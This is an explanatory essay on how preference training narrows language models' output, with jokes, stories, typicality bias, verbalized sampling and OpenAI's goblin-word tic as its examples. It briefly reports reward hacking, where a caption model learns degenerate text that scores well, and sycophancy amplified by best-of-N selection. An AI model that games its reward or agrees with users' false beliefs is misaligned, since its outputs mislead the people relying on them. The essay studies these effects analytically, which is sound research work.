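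The covariance and the average on the right are taken over the reference model's responses. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of the coefficient used here, so these formulas are converted from theirs. Training multiplies a response's probability by e^(r/β), so a behavior becomes more common exactly when the responses that show it tend to have larger values of this factor.

For a feature that a response either has or lacks, the change in its frequency is

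p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

where *p* is the old frequency, m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) among responses with the feature, and m₀ is the average among those without it. In the example with β at 0.1, m₁ is 2.61 times m₀, and the formula gives the same rise of 12.5 percentage points.

Shapira and colleagues point out that when the reference model almost always or almost never shows a behavior, p(1 − p) is close to zero, so optimization barely changes how often the behavior appears. This becomes less true as β shrinks. At β = 0.02, a phrase with the same edge of 0.096 would go from 0.01% of replies to about 1.2%.

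When optimization is weak, the change is approximately Cov(g, r) / β, so a feature spreads if responses with it score higher on average. When optimization is strong, the highest-scoring examples matter most. Suppose, as an invented example, that nine in ten puns score 0.1 below other jokes and the tenth scores 0.5 above them. Puns then score 0.04 lower on average. If they start as 10% of the model's jokes, training at β = 1 reduces them slightly, to 9.8%. Training at β = 0.1 raises them to 63%, and nearly all of these are the high-scoring kind. A kind of joke that usually fails with raters could therefore still become the majority.

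The average reward gap comes from comparisons between a response that has the feature and one that lacks it. If raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model, the gap is positive exactly when the feature's average log-odds of winning those comparisons is positive. A feature can therefore win most comparisons and still have a negative gap. For example, a style of joke that wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten and 1% of the time in the tenth wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds is −0.09. Converting a 52.4% win rate into an edge of 0.096 assumes that the feature has about the same effect in every pair.

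A developer can also apply a reward model without any training, by having the language model write *N* responses and keeping the one with the highest reward. For this method, called best-of-N, the change in the average of *g* is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's responses that score no higher than the given one. This method depends only on the order of the scores. If 10% of responses have a feature and the responses are otherwise equal, even a tiny edge puts those responses on top. The chance that at least one of ten candidates has the feature is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, so it would appear in 65% of the chosen responses.

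Shapira and colleagues tested their predictions on sycophancy, which they define as agreeing with a user's false belief. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user asked whether the model was sure. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. As N grew, best-of-N selection produced more agreement on those prompts and less on the others.

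This is good evidence that the reward gap predicts the direction of the change, though mostly for best-of-N sampling, not training. The theorem holds for any measurable behavior, such as using puns or exclamation marks. Applying it to wit is an inference, because Shapira and colleagues did not measure whether reward models favor any feature of witty writing.

They also derived the smallest correction that would stop a behavior from becoming more common. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every response that shows the behavior, where

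λ = max(0, β ln(m₁ / m₀))

In the first example, λ is 0.096, which is exactly the raters' edge. For the puns at β = 0.1, λ is 0.27, although puns have a lower average reward than other jokes. Of all the models that show the behavior no more often than the reference model, the corrected model is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

The correction needs a program that reliably detects the behavior, which is easy for emoji but much harder for a stale punchline. A model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes. The penalty also keeps the feature at its old frequency even if raters had good reason to want more of it. Removing one bias can also shift the pressure onto related ones. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that reward models rely on several correlated features at once, so a penalty on length could push the model toward other features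 that usually accompany length.

### A preference for probable text

So far, the raters' preference has concerned one feature at a time. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose a broader preference that would narrow a model's output across every subject. They argue from psychology that people like what they have met before and think better of text that is easy to process. Raters should then favor typical text even when it is no better, which the researchers call typicality bias. They measure how typical a response is by its probability under a base language model and write the reward as

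r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y) + ε

The first term is the response's real quality. The weight α sets the strength of the bias, and ε is noise that is the same for all responses to a prompt, so it doesn't affect their ranking. Putting this reward into the solution above gives

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^γ × e^(r_true(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

If several jokes are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, and training raises their original probabilities to the power γ. Any positive α makes γ larger than 1, so typicality acts as a tiebreaker, making common jokes more common and rare ones rarer. The table shows this effect for five equally good jokes.

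| Joke | Before training | γ = 1.29 | γ = 2 | γ = 6.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 45% | 56% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 31% | 32% | 13% |
| C | 15% | 13% | 8% | 0.1% |
| D | 10% | 8% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| E | 5% | 3% | 1% | under 0.1% |

Zhang and colleagues looked for the bias in HelpSteer, a collection of replies that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of replies to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, the reply that was more probable under a base model tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of about 0.07. A reply one standard deviation more typical than its rival would be rated more helpful about 59% of the time. When the researchers used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead, the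 estimates were 0.46 and 0.49.

They also checked four other preference datasets with five base models. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred reply in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. These results are weaker evidence about people because GPT-4 made the judgments in one dataset, another mixed several kinds of judgment, and the researchers couldn't match the replies on correctness.

Matching replies on correctness does not control for the other qualities that make a reply helpful. A clear, well-organized answer may be both more helpful and more probable than a muddled one that is equally correct. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the probability range, so some of the apparent preference for typical text may be a preference for coherent text. HelpSteer's raters were judging helpfulness, and α could be smaller,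 or even negative, when people judge originality instead. The undergraduates who compared GPT-5's stories with GPT-4o's tended to prefer the less predictable ones.

The units also need converting, because the formula for γ uses the log-probability of a whole response, but Zhang and colleagues fitted α to the average log-probability per token. For jokes of 20 tokens, the average is a twentieth of the total, so an α of 0.57 per token becomes about 0.029. With β at 0.1, γ is then 1.29. Without the conversion, it would be 6.7. The table has a column for each of these values. With the smaller exponent, the most common joke rises only from 40% to 45%, far short of mode collapse, in which a model gives nearly the same few answers every time. Under strong optimization, with β at 0.02, γ would be 2.4, so the measured bias could still narrow a model's jokes considerably.

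The derivation also uses the same model as the standard of typicality and as the reference model for the penalty. In practice, the reference model has usually had further training on example replies, so the jokes it is most likely to produce may differ from the base model's.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, requires no retraining. Instead of asking for one joke about coffee, for example, the user asks for five and the probability of each. When the researchers asked a model for one joke five times, it gave the same one every time, in which the coffee files a police report because it got mugged. The new prompt produced five different jokes, including one that calls sad coffee "depresso".

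A narrowed model gives the most typical response to whatever it is asked. If asked for one joke, it gives the most typical joke. If asked for a list, it gives a typical list, which has to contain several jokes but doesn't indicate how common each should be. If asked for a set of jokes with probabilities, it can approximate the distribution that the base model learned. When the researchers asked Claude 4 Sonnet for US states with probabilities, the averages over ten trials came close to how often each state appears in a large collection of training text. Direct requests kept returning states such as California and Texas.

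In tests on poems, stories and jokes, verbalized sampling raised variety to between 1.6 and 2.1 times the level of direct requests, according to software that compares the meanings of texts. People also judged pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar):

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
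| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, asking for a plain list achieved about nine-tenths of the improvement in variety. The software's scores are consistent with this, at 30.0% for single jokes, 58.8% for lists and 62.5% for lists with probabilities. Someone who wants varied jokes can get most of the benefit by asking for several at once. Including the probabilities made more difference for stories and poems. It also lets the user ask only for answers below a chosen probability, which increased variety further.

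More variety is useful only if the writing stays good. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which graded the texts, scored poems from verbalized sampling about as high as those from other methods. Smaller models tended to lose some quality, while larger ones maintained it better and gained more variety. Generating five candidates also takes longer and costs more than generating one.

The success of verbalized sampling is weak evidence that typicality bias caused the narrowing, because asking for a range of answers could help whatever the cause. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) examined prompts on which a model should have chosen evenly among several options. More than 94% of requests produced the same option. The paper traces this failure to training models to follow instructions. Models that can describe a spread of answers but can't produce it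 one answer at a time would benefit from verbalized sampling even if their raters didn't prefer typical text.

### Majorities, penalties and the source of the narrowing

Several researchers blame the training objective instead of the raters. Slocum and colleagues consider a population in which a share *p* prefers one response and the rest prefer another. The ideal trained model then gives the first response a probability proportional to

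π_ref(y) × p^(1/β)

The same exponential reweighting applies when the reward is written as a vote share. If 80% of people prefer one joke, the odds in its favor are 4 to 1. With β at 0.1, training raises those odds to the tenth power, which is about a million to one. A model that told both jokes equally often before training now tells the majority's favorite 99.9999% of the time, even though 20% of people prefer the other.

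Optimization can enlarge a small preference even without typicality bias. Slocum and colleagues give the example of a person who has no strong preference between two synonyms. If the person preferred one of them 52.4% of the time, optimization would raise that word's share from 50% to 72% at β = 0.1, and to 99.99% at β = 0.01.

Training is sometimes meant to enlarge a majority. Rafailov and colleagues point out that if half of people believe a misconception, nobody wants a model to repeat it in half of its answers. Slocum and colleagues add that favoring the majority helps filter out random error, which may explain much of the raters' disagreement on 37% of comparisons in the HH-RLHF dataset. Neither argument is much reason to train a model to tell only one of two good jokes.

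Researchers disagree about the role of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues say that it preserves variety and prevents collapse onto single high-reward answers, while Slocum and colleagues say that it reduces diversity. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the pressure toward collapse comes from maximizing the average reward and that the penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the last view, since a larger β always brings the model closer to the reference model. But Slocum and colleagues are right that the penalty controls both how varied the output is and how closely it follows the reference model, which a developer may want to set separately.

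Their remedy splits the penalty in two. One weight, *a*, rewards variety, and β now controls only the pull toward text that the reference model finds probable. The solution becomes

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(β/a) × e^(r(y)/a)

Setting *a* equal to β restores ordinary training. Setting it to 1 would give the two jokes their 80% and 20% shares if the reference model was equally likely to produce either. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, intermediate values worked best because too much variety lowered quality.

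A model can also be narrow because its reference model was. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, show that even with a perfect reward model, the trained model produces responses in proportion to people's preferences only if β is 1 and the reference model assigns every response the same probability, which no real language model does. They tried replacing the penalty with a reward for variety alone, which gives the right proportions in theory. In one small model, this produced text so improbable that they had to bring the reference model back to rule out nonsense.

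GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026) point out in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that when rewards are equal, training leaves the responses in their old proportions, whatever the value of β. They propose raising the reward of good but improbable responses. To make joke E as common as joke A, which began eight times as probable, a developer would add β ln 8 to E's reward, or about 0.21 at β = 0.1. In Zhang and colleagues' terms, doing this for every good joke means setting α to −β, which makes the exponent γ zero and all five jokes equally likely.

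One formula therefore covers both the explanations based on raters and those based on the objective. Typicality bias enters as α/β, so its effect depends on both the raters and the strength of the optimization. If α were zero, equally rewarded jokes would stay in the same proportions, but optimization would still amplify any small difference in reward, deserved or not. Zhang and colleagues' evidence makes typicality bias a plausible contributor to repetitive jokes but doesn't establish it as the main cause, and no one has measured α for jokes.

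Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to imitate a set of responses, and at best the model produces them in the same proportions. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. It divides the model's figure by the figure for the people the model should imitate, so a ratio above 1 means too little variety. For the five jokes above, the chance of a match is 28.5% before training and 42% at γ = 2.

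On survey questions, three of the four models the researchers tested began with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough fine-tuning on people's answers, all four came close to 1, the human level. On programming tasks, where the researchers measured similarity instead of exact matches, the models started on both sides of the human level, at 0.74 to 1.64, and moved toward it. Fine-tuning therefore need not narrow a model's output and can restore variety that a model lacks. Skobelev and colleagues note that more data would not similarly remove the narrowing caused by preference optimization. More comparisons let a reward model estimate raters' preferences more accurately, but the exponential reweighting still enlarges those preferences.

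## What preference training did to stories and jokes in experiments

Language models write more similar stories after training, as the formulas predict. But in some model families, most of the variety disappears during supervised fine-tuning, before preference optimization begins. After small models had learned to write jokes and cartoon captions by imitating good examples, preference training did not make their output any funnier.

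### The same 25 jokes

Jentzsch and Kersting collected 1,008 jokes from ChatGPT in early 2023 for their paper *ChatGPT is fun, but it is not funny!* (2023). They used ten wordings, such as "I would love to hear a joke", and started a new conversation for each request. Of the 1,008 jokes, 917 were versions of the same 25. Four puns made up about half of the total: a scarecrow outstanding in his field (140 times), a tomato that saw the salad dressing (122), a math book with too many problems (121) and atoms that make up everything (119).

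All 25 were old jokes that an ordinary internet search would find. About half of the remaining answers altered these jokes, and some alterations lost the point. In one joke, a man puts his watch in a blender to make time fly. In an altered version, he puts his money in the blender, also to make time fly.

OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on human preferences, but Jentzsch and Kersting had no earlier version to compare it with. Their count therefore can't show which part of the training caused the repetition.

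Models released after that version of ChatGPT also told the atoms pun. In an informal test, *What's up with different LLMs generating near-identical answers?*, OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all gave it when asked for a funny joke. The test took only one answer to that request from each model, so it doesn't show how often each tells the pun. When the tester asked each model for five more jokes, only one joke turned up twice. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that asking for several jokes at once restores much of the variety.

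*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested newer models much more systematically on single words. It gave 105 models 96 prompts such as "Name a tree", mostly eight times each. When asked for a tree, the models answered "oak" 95% of the time. When they could pick any word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". The models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories with comparable human data.

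Parikh scored each model, in bits, by how improbable its answers were among the other models' answers. A score one bit lower means the answers are twice as probable. OpenAI's models fell from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Anthropic's fell from 2.29 for Claude 3 Haiku to 1.00 for Claude Opus 4.5, then rose to 1.98 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Across all developers, Parikh found that newer models were not reliably more or less conventional than older ones after allowing for model size class.

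### A fall in original wording

The other early finding comes from *AI as Humanity's Salieri* (2024), which compared models before and after training on human feedback. The paper introduced the Creativity Index, which is higher when less of a text matches existing writing on the web. After the training, the models' average score fell by 30.1% when only word-for-word matches counted, and by 8.9% when passages with a similar meaning counted too.

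The models evidently picked up more stock phrases, while the content of their writing changed less. The paper suggests that they learned styles people prefer, but this is a guess about the cause, since the comparison did not test what the raters liked.

Readers may not notice such a fall. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected human ratings of 100 stories by people and 100 by five language models. The Creativity Index had a correlation of 0.07 with rated creativity, and its correlation with each of the ten other rated qualities was no higher than 0.11.

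*CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) included the index in a set of tests for 17 newer models. Measures of novelty often correlated weakly or negatively with the other measures of creativity. The study compared finished models with one another, so its results don't show whether training on feedback still lowers the index.

### Where in training the variety disappears

Developers usually train a base model with supervised fine-tuning, then preference optimization, then reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as math problems. Outsiders can't trace a change to one of these stages unless the developer releases a copy of the model from the end of each.

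Olmo 3 is an open model family, so researchers can compare its models at different stages of training. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters. The Think versions reason before they answer, the Instruct versions answer directly, and the RL-Zero versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The researchers generated 16 answers to every prompt and used software to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety, averaged over 15 kinds of task.

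| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Direct preference optimization | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Nearly all of Think's loss of variety came in supervised fine-tuning, when it imitated answers from just two other models. In Instruct, preference training caused much of the loss. Although the table suggests a more direct route, Instruct's fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had kept 38% of the variety. A broader set of examples raised that to 62%, and direct preference optimization then cut it to 39%.

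On story prompts, the finished Think and Instruct models told much the same stories from one answer to the next, but in more varied words than the base model. Sixteen answers from the base model contained the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories, compared with about 2.6 for sixteen answers from either finished model. Think's score for varied vocabulary rose from 0.23 to 0.80.

GPT-4.1-mini, acting as the judge, chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero kept almost all of the base model's variety and won only about half of its comparisons. A language model's judgments of fiction call for caution, because in Tutone and colleagues' study, one gave every machine-written story the top mark for creativity, while people saw no significant difference between those stories and the human ones. Still, the base model's low vocabulary score suggests that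 its stories were repetitive, so some of the preference for the finished models is probably deserved.

Some of the lost variety was among wrong answers, so losing it does no harm. Karouzos and colleagues checked for this on tasks with verifiable answers by measuring variety among only the correct ones. By that measure, 38% of the drop in variety remained on one set of programming problems, and 83% remained on a test of following exact instructions. Stories have no answer key, so nobody can measure in the same way how many of the lost stories were worth keeping.

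Other studies found the largest loss at different stages. Parikh found that, in three open model series, supervised fine-tuning was the largest step toward the answers that all models give, with little change afterward. Karouzos and colleagues cite work by Peeperkorn and others in which direct preference optimization caused the steepest drop in narrative variety. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) measures variety by how improbable each new answer is under a language model given the earlier ones. By that measure, variety fell at every stage.

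### Flatter stories

Narrowing can mean fewer distinct stories, but it can also occur within a story. In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) looked for this second kind. They had four versions of Olmo 32B continue 3,023 stories from The New Yorker and 330 stories by nonprofessional writers, each cut off at several points. A classifier then labeled the main emotion of every sentence. The table gives approximate shares for the New Yorker stories.

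| Sentences showing | Human authors | Base model | Finished model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | 20% | 47% | 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 13% |
| No strong emotion | 29% | 13% | 45% |

The base model's stories were melodramatic, and training made them read almost like reports. Compared with human writing, the base model had 27 percentage points too much conflict and the finished model had about 12 points too little. The gap for surprise or curiosity shrank from 12 points to 8, and the gap for neutral sentences stayed at 16. These figures don't support the claim in *Narrative Flattening* that training left the model further from human writing than it started, but on the muted side.

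This weakens the paper's case against a more favorable interpretation of the data, that training acts like an editor who tones down an excitable writer. The paper's stronger argument is that the finished model's continuations were much calmer than New Yorker stories, which had already been professionally edited.

The stories also moved between topics more evenly after training, whereas human authors alternate between dwelling on a subject and jumping to a new one. The unevenness of these jumps was 8% below the human level in the base model, 15% below after supervised fine-tuning and 22% below after preference optimization.

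Preference optimization had its largest effect on style. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the variation among five continuations of the same opening to 83% of the base model's level, and preference optimization reduced it to about 40%. The effect of supervised fine-tuning is harder to interpret because the base model received only the start of the story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it.

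Finished versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 also wrote continuations with less conflict and surprise than their base versions did. Those comparisons included no intermediate versions, so they can't show which training stage was responsible. No readers judged the continuations, and the researchers don't claim that the flatter ones are worse.

### Training on jokes and captions

Several projects have tested whether training a model on comic preferences makes it funnier. For HumorGen, Ajayi and Mitra had two larger models write 24 jokes for each of 1,200 prompts, in the voices of six comic characters such as a cynic and an absurdist. Llama 3.3 70B ranked the jokes, and the researchers then trained a small Qwen chat model to imitate the ten best for each prompt.

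From there the researchers tried two kinds of preference training. One was direct preference optimization on pairs of high-ranked and low-ranked jokes, with β at 0.1. The other, which they call O-GRPO, weighted each joke by how far it ranked above or below the other jokes for the same prompt. The table shows ratings from a tournament on 50 news headlines, with language models as judges.

| Training | Rating |
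|---|---|
| Starting chat model | 686 |
| Imitation of the best jokes | 1,145 |
| Imitation, then direct preference optimization | 1,137 |
| Imitation, then O-GRPO | 1,094 |

On the usual scale for such ratings, the model trained by imitation would win about 93% of comparisons with the starting model. Direct preference optimization added nothing to this gain. In a larger test with 400 prompts, one judge rated imitation slightly ahead and another rated it slightly behind, but both gaps could be due to chance.

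Ajayi and Mitra blamed O-GRPO's poor performance on its weights, which were negative for most jokes. When they balanced the weights, the rating fell to 955, so that explanation was at best incomplete.

The project's human evaluation does not settle the matter, because it included only five pairs comparing imitation with direct preference optimization, judged by three voters for a total of 15 votes. The comparison also doesn't fully separate the two methods. The "imitation" model was trained only on jokes that Llama, the judge, ranked highly, so its output already reflected the judge's preferences before preference training started.

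Llama also tagged the jokes with reasons they won or lost. It tagged 96% of the winners as having a well-placed punchline and 72% as concise, and it tagged 65% of the losers as clichéd. It tagged strengths only in winners and flaws only in losers, so we can't tell whether the losing jokes had well-placed punchlines too.

*Generating humor with information-theoretic reward signals* (Lange, 2026), a master's thesis on New Yorker cartoon captions, provides a better human test. Lange first trained a Qwen3 model to imitate highly rated captions written by people, then used reinforcement learning. The reward combined the score from a reward model trained on the public's ratings with a formula that favors captions that are surprising but still relevant to the cartoon.

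Lange collected 920 rankings, in each of which a participant ranked three captions for a cartoon. Participants strongly preferred captions written by people, and they rated captions from reinforcement learning no higher than those from imitation alone. Direct preference optimization did not improve on imitation either. Some versions of the reward made the results worse, because the model learned to produce degenerate text that scored well.

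Lange traces the failure to the reward, which depended more on a caption's tone than on its joke. For one cartoon, the public's favorite was "Pachydermatologists", which works only if the reader sees the hunters in the picture as parasites on an elephant's skin. The reward model gave a higher score to "I prefer it to the spray", a line that would suit any joke about skin trouble. When Lange removed stray @ characters from 642 captions, 70.5% of them scored higher.

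The task may also be too hard for a reward model. During reinforcement learning, the model has to rank captions by a single writer, which are usually close in quality. Even after Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-4o on the public's choices, it was much less accurate at comparing captions that were ranked closer together.

### Training on stories

The most favorable result for preference training comes from *Rewarding Creativity*. Li and colleagues built a reward model from screenwriters' choices and used it to train a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model to continue stories from descriptions of the characters, the plot so far and an outline of what should happen next. They report that the trained model's stories were significantly better overall than those of their baselines, which included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

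Comparing the final Qwen model with the same model after imitation training shows the effect of the reward more clearly than comparing it with Gemini, since the two Qwen versions differ only in reinforcement learning. The win over Gemini could also reflect Qwen's earlier training on about 30 billion tokens of story-related text and on example continuations.

Stories may also suit this kind of training better than jokes, because part of the task is close to checkable. A continuation can contradict a character's history or skip an event in the outline, and a reward model can learn to detect these errors. Some of the gain in overall quality may therefore come from better consistency rather than greater creativity.

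### Whether raters caused the loss

A drop in variety does not show that raters prefer conventional writing. To show that, a study would have to establish that raters favor a feature and that it becomes more common after training on their choices. Most of the work above does neither. *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, *I've Seen How This Goes*, Karouzos and colleagues, and Parikh all measured a loss of variety without measuring raters' preferences. *Narrative Flattening* lists raters who reward conventional stories as one of several possible causes, along with fine-tuning examples written in the style of instructions and reports.

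Models can repeat the same few jokes, the most familiar symptom of lost diversity, even without preference training. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) prints ten answers to "Tell me a funny joke" from a model after ordinary supervised fine-tuning. Four are about a chicken at a séance and three are the atoms pun.

Human raters may still be partly responsible, though, because fine-tuning can pass on their taste indirectly. Some of the answers that Olmo's Instruct model imitated came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. However, some of the model's preference data came from a GPT model's judgments, so the 23 points it lost in preference optimization don't directly measure human taste.

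Tutone and colleagues found that people gave slightly higher ratings to stories that were more predictable to a language model. Unpredictability correlated at −0.23 with effectiveness and −0.21 with elaboration. This is a little evidence of typicality bias in people's taste itself. But the sample mixed human and machine stories, and people also rated the machine stories as more elaborate, so predictability may simply have reflected which stories were written by machines.

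Lange's work comes closest to showing a particular preference grow. In a second task, the model had to make a news headline funny by replacing one word. After reinforcement learning, it drew on almost the same replacement words as before but used its favorites more often. This strengthened the combined reward's preference, and the caption study gives no evidence that people shared it. Juzek and Ward's study of overused words is still the best example of a preference that raters themselves may hold. Those words became far more common after training, but raters' liking for them was too slight to be sure of.

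### Rewarding variety along with quality

Developers can try to prevent the narrowing by changing what the training rewards. *Narrative Flattening* describes two variations on preference optimization from 2025 that do this. Lanchantin and colleagues built their preference pairs so that the chosen response was rare as well as good. Chung and colleagues added terms to direct preference optimization that reward a response for deviating. *Narrative Flattening* objects that neither method specifies which differences matter in a story, so a new name for the hero and a new plot both count as variety.

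Variety can also make jokes worse. The study with the séance chickens tested TOFU, a replacement for ordinary fine-tuning that is meant to keep answers diverse. Its jokes included a duck in a bar and an alligator in a vest (an investigator). But another joke told the listener not to put clothes under trees because of the squirrels, and the séance chicken now wanted to reach the "ouff-side". Software that compares texts would count the last two as new jokes.

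*Forty Shades of Blue* uses a method called MODA, which gives the model a numbered label with each request and trains it to respond differently to different numbers. MODA rewards an answer for being different only if its quality exceeds a threshold, which depends on the prompt and on the quality of a fixed reference model's answers. Without such a threshold, a model can earn the reward by switching languages, rambling or ignoring the question.

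Compared with the base model, MODA raised variety by 29.1% and general ability by 22.4%, so the two can rise together. These figures don't show how much, if at all, training for variety limited the gain in ability. That would require a comparison with a model that went through the same training for quality alone.

Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, studied supervised fine-tuning instead. They had models write stories beginning "Once upon a time", and another model recorded eight attributes of each story, such as its genre, location and main character's name. They measured variety as the entropy of those attributes. Location, for example, has an entropy of 0 bits if every story takes place in a forest, and 1 bit if half take place in a forest and half in a city.

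Larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but among fine-tuned models, variety decreased with size. It also decreased with more fine-tuning examples. This seems to conflict with what Skobelev and colleagues found when they fine-tuned models on people's answers, but the results agree if fine-tuning pulls a model toward the variety of its examples, whether that is greater or less than the model's own. Larger models fit the examples more closely, so examples with little variety reduce theirs more. Asking for several stories at once increased variety, as it does for jokes, but not to the level of the base models.

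Springer and colleagues' remedy separates what a text is about from how the model writes it. In pretraining, each document follows a short annotation of its topic, field, events and characters, so the model learns to produce a wide range of annotations. Fine-tuning also includes annotations, but it trains the model only to write the responses that go with them, so the way the model chooses a subject doesn't change. When someone asks for a story, the model first generates an annotation and then writes a story to match.

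In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, Springer and colleagues' method closed about 85% of the gap in story variety between fine-tuned and base models. They also report a better balance of variety and quality than ordinary fine-tuning gives. The method requires annotating the pretraining documents, so developers can't apply it to a finished model. Springer and colleagues tested it on fine-tuning by imitation, and it is unclear whether the variety would survive a later round of preference optimization.

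## Verbal habits in released models and the goblin case

In April 2026, OpenAI traced a growing number of references to goblins in ChatGPT's replies to a reward meant to encourage a playful style. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) follows the habit through several released models.

### From a complaint to a reward

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after launching GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked colleagues to include both words in the check. Since the launch, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can become that much more common and still be rare, and OpenAI was not alarmed at the time.

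With GPT-5.4, employees and users noticed a larger increase. This time OpenAI found that creature words were especially common in replies to people who had chosen "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Its standing instructions told the model to be playful, enthusiastic about knowledge and quick to undercut pretension. Nerdy replies made up 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but contained 66.7% of the goblins. The average Nerdy reply therefore had

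(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

times as many goblins as the average reply without that personality.

Training may not explain all of that gap. The instructions ask for playful language, and people who choose a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. OpenAI accepts that the instructions partly explain the quirkiness.

To look for a cause in training, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither word. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, it tended to give higher scores to outputs with either word.

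OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but the smallest number that produces 76.2% is 21, with 16 favoring the creature words. If the reward didn't depend on these words and the datasets were independent, a result at least that high would occur about one time in 75, so the tendency is probably real. OpenAI also doesn't give the size of the advantage, which matters because, with β at 0.1, increasing the advantage from 0.1 to 0.5 would increase the multiplier on a word's odds from 2.7 to 148.

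The audit also can't separate the effect of the word from that of the writing around it. A reply with a goblin in it probably has more metaphors and jokes than one without, and the reward may have favored those. OpenAI could test this by replacing "goblin" with a plainer word and scoring the reply again, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did with jargon and lists. Under Shapira and colleagues' theorem, the word can spread even if it doesn't itself earn the reward.

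### Goblins without the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions. Yet it found that mentions of goblins and gremlins rose during training by nearly the same proportion with and without those instructions. As an example with invented numbers, if mentions doubled from 78 to 156 per 10,000 Nerdy replies, they would also rise from about 1 to about 2 per 10,000 other replies.

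The formula for ideal training doesn't predict this, because it treats every prompt separately, so a reward on one set of prompts doesn't affect responses to others. A real model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so a habit it learns under one set of instructions can appear under another.

OpenAI describes a second way for the habit to spread. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs as examples for supervised fine-tuning. If playful outputs that mention goblins earn high rewards, they enter the examples, and the next round of training teaches the model to imitate them. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" or "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate. The evidence for this feedback loop is weaker than the evidence for the reward, because OpenAI reports no comparison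 with a model trained on the same data without the creatures.

The company retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. If Nerdy users then received ordinary replies, goblin mentions should have fallen by about two-thirds. The drop confirms that goblin mentions were concentrated in Nerdy replies. It doesn't test the effect of the reward, because retiring a personality changes the model's instructions but not its training.

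OpenAI also removed the reward from later training and filtered out training data with creature words. Both fixes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed this as soon as they tested the model in Codex, and the company added an instruction against it. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice in the model's prompt and banned mentions of all animals and creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction can hide the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that deletes the instruction, for users who want the model to mention goblins.

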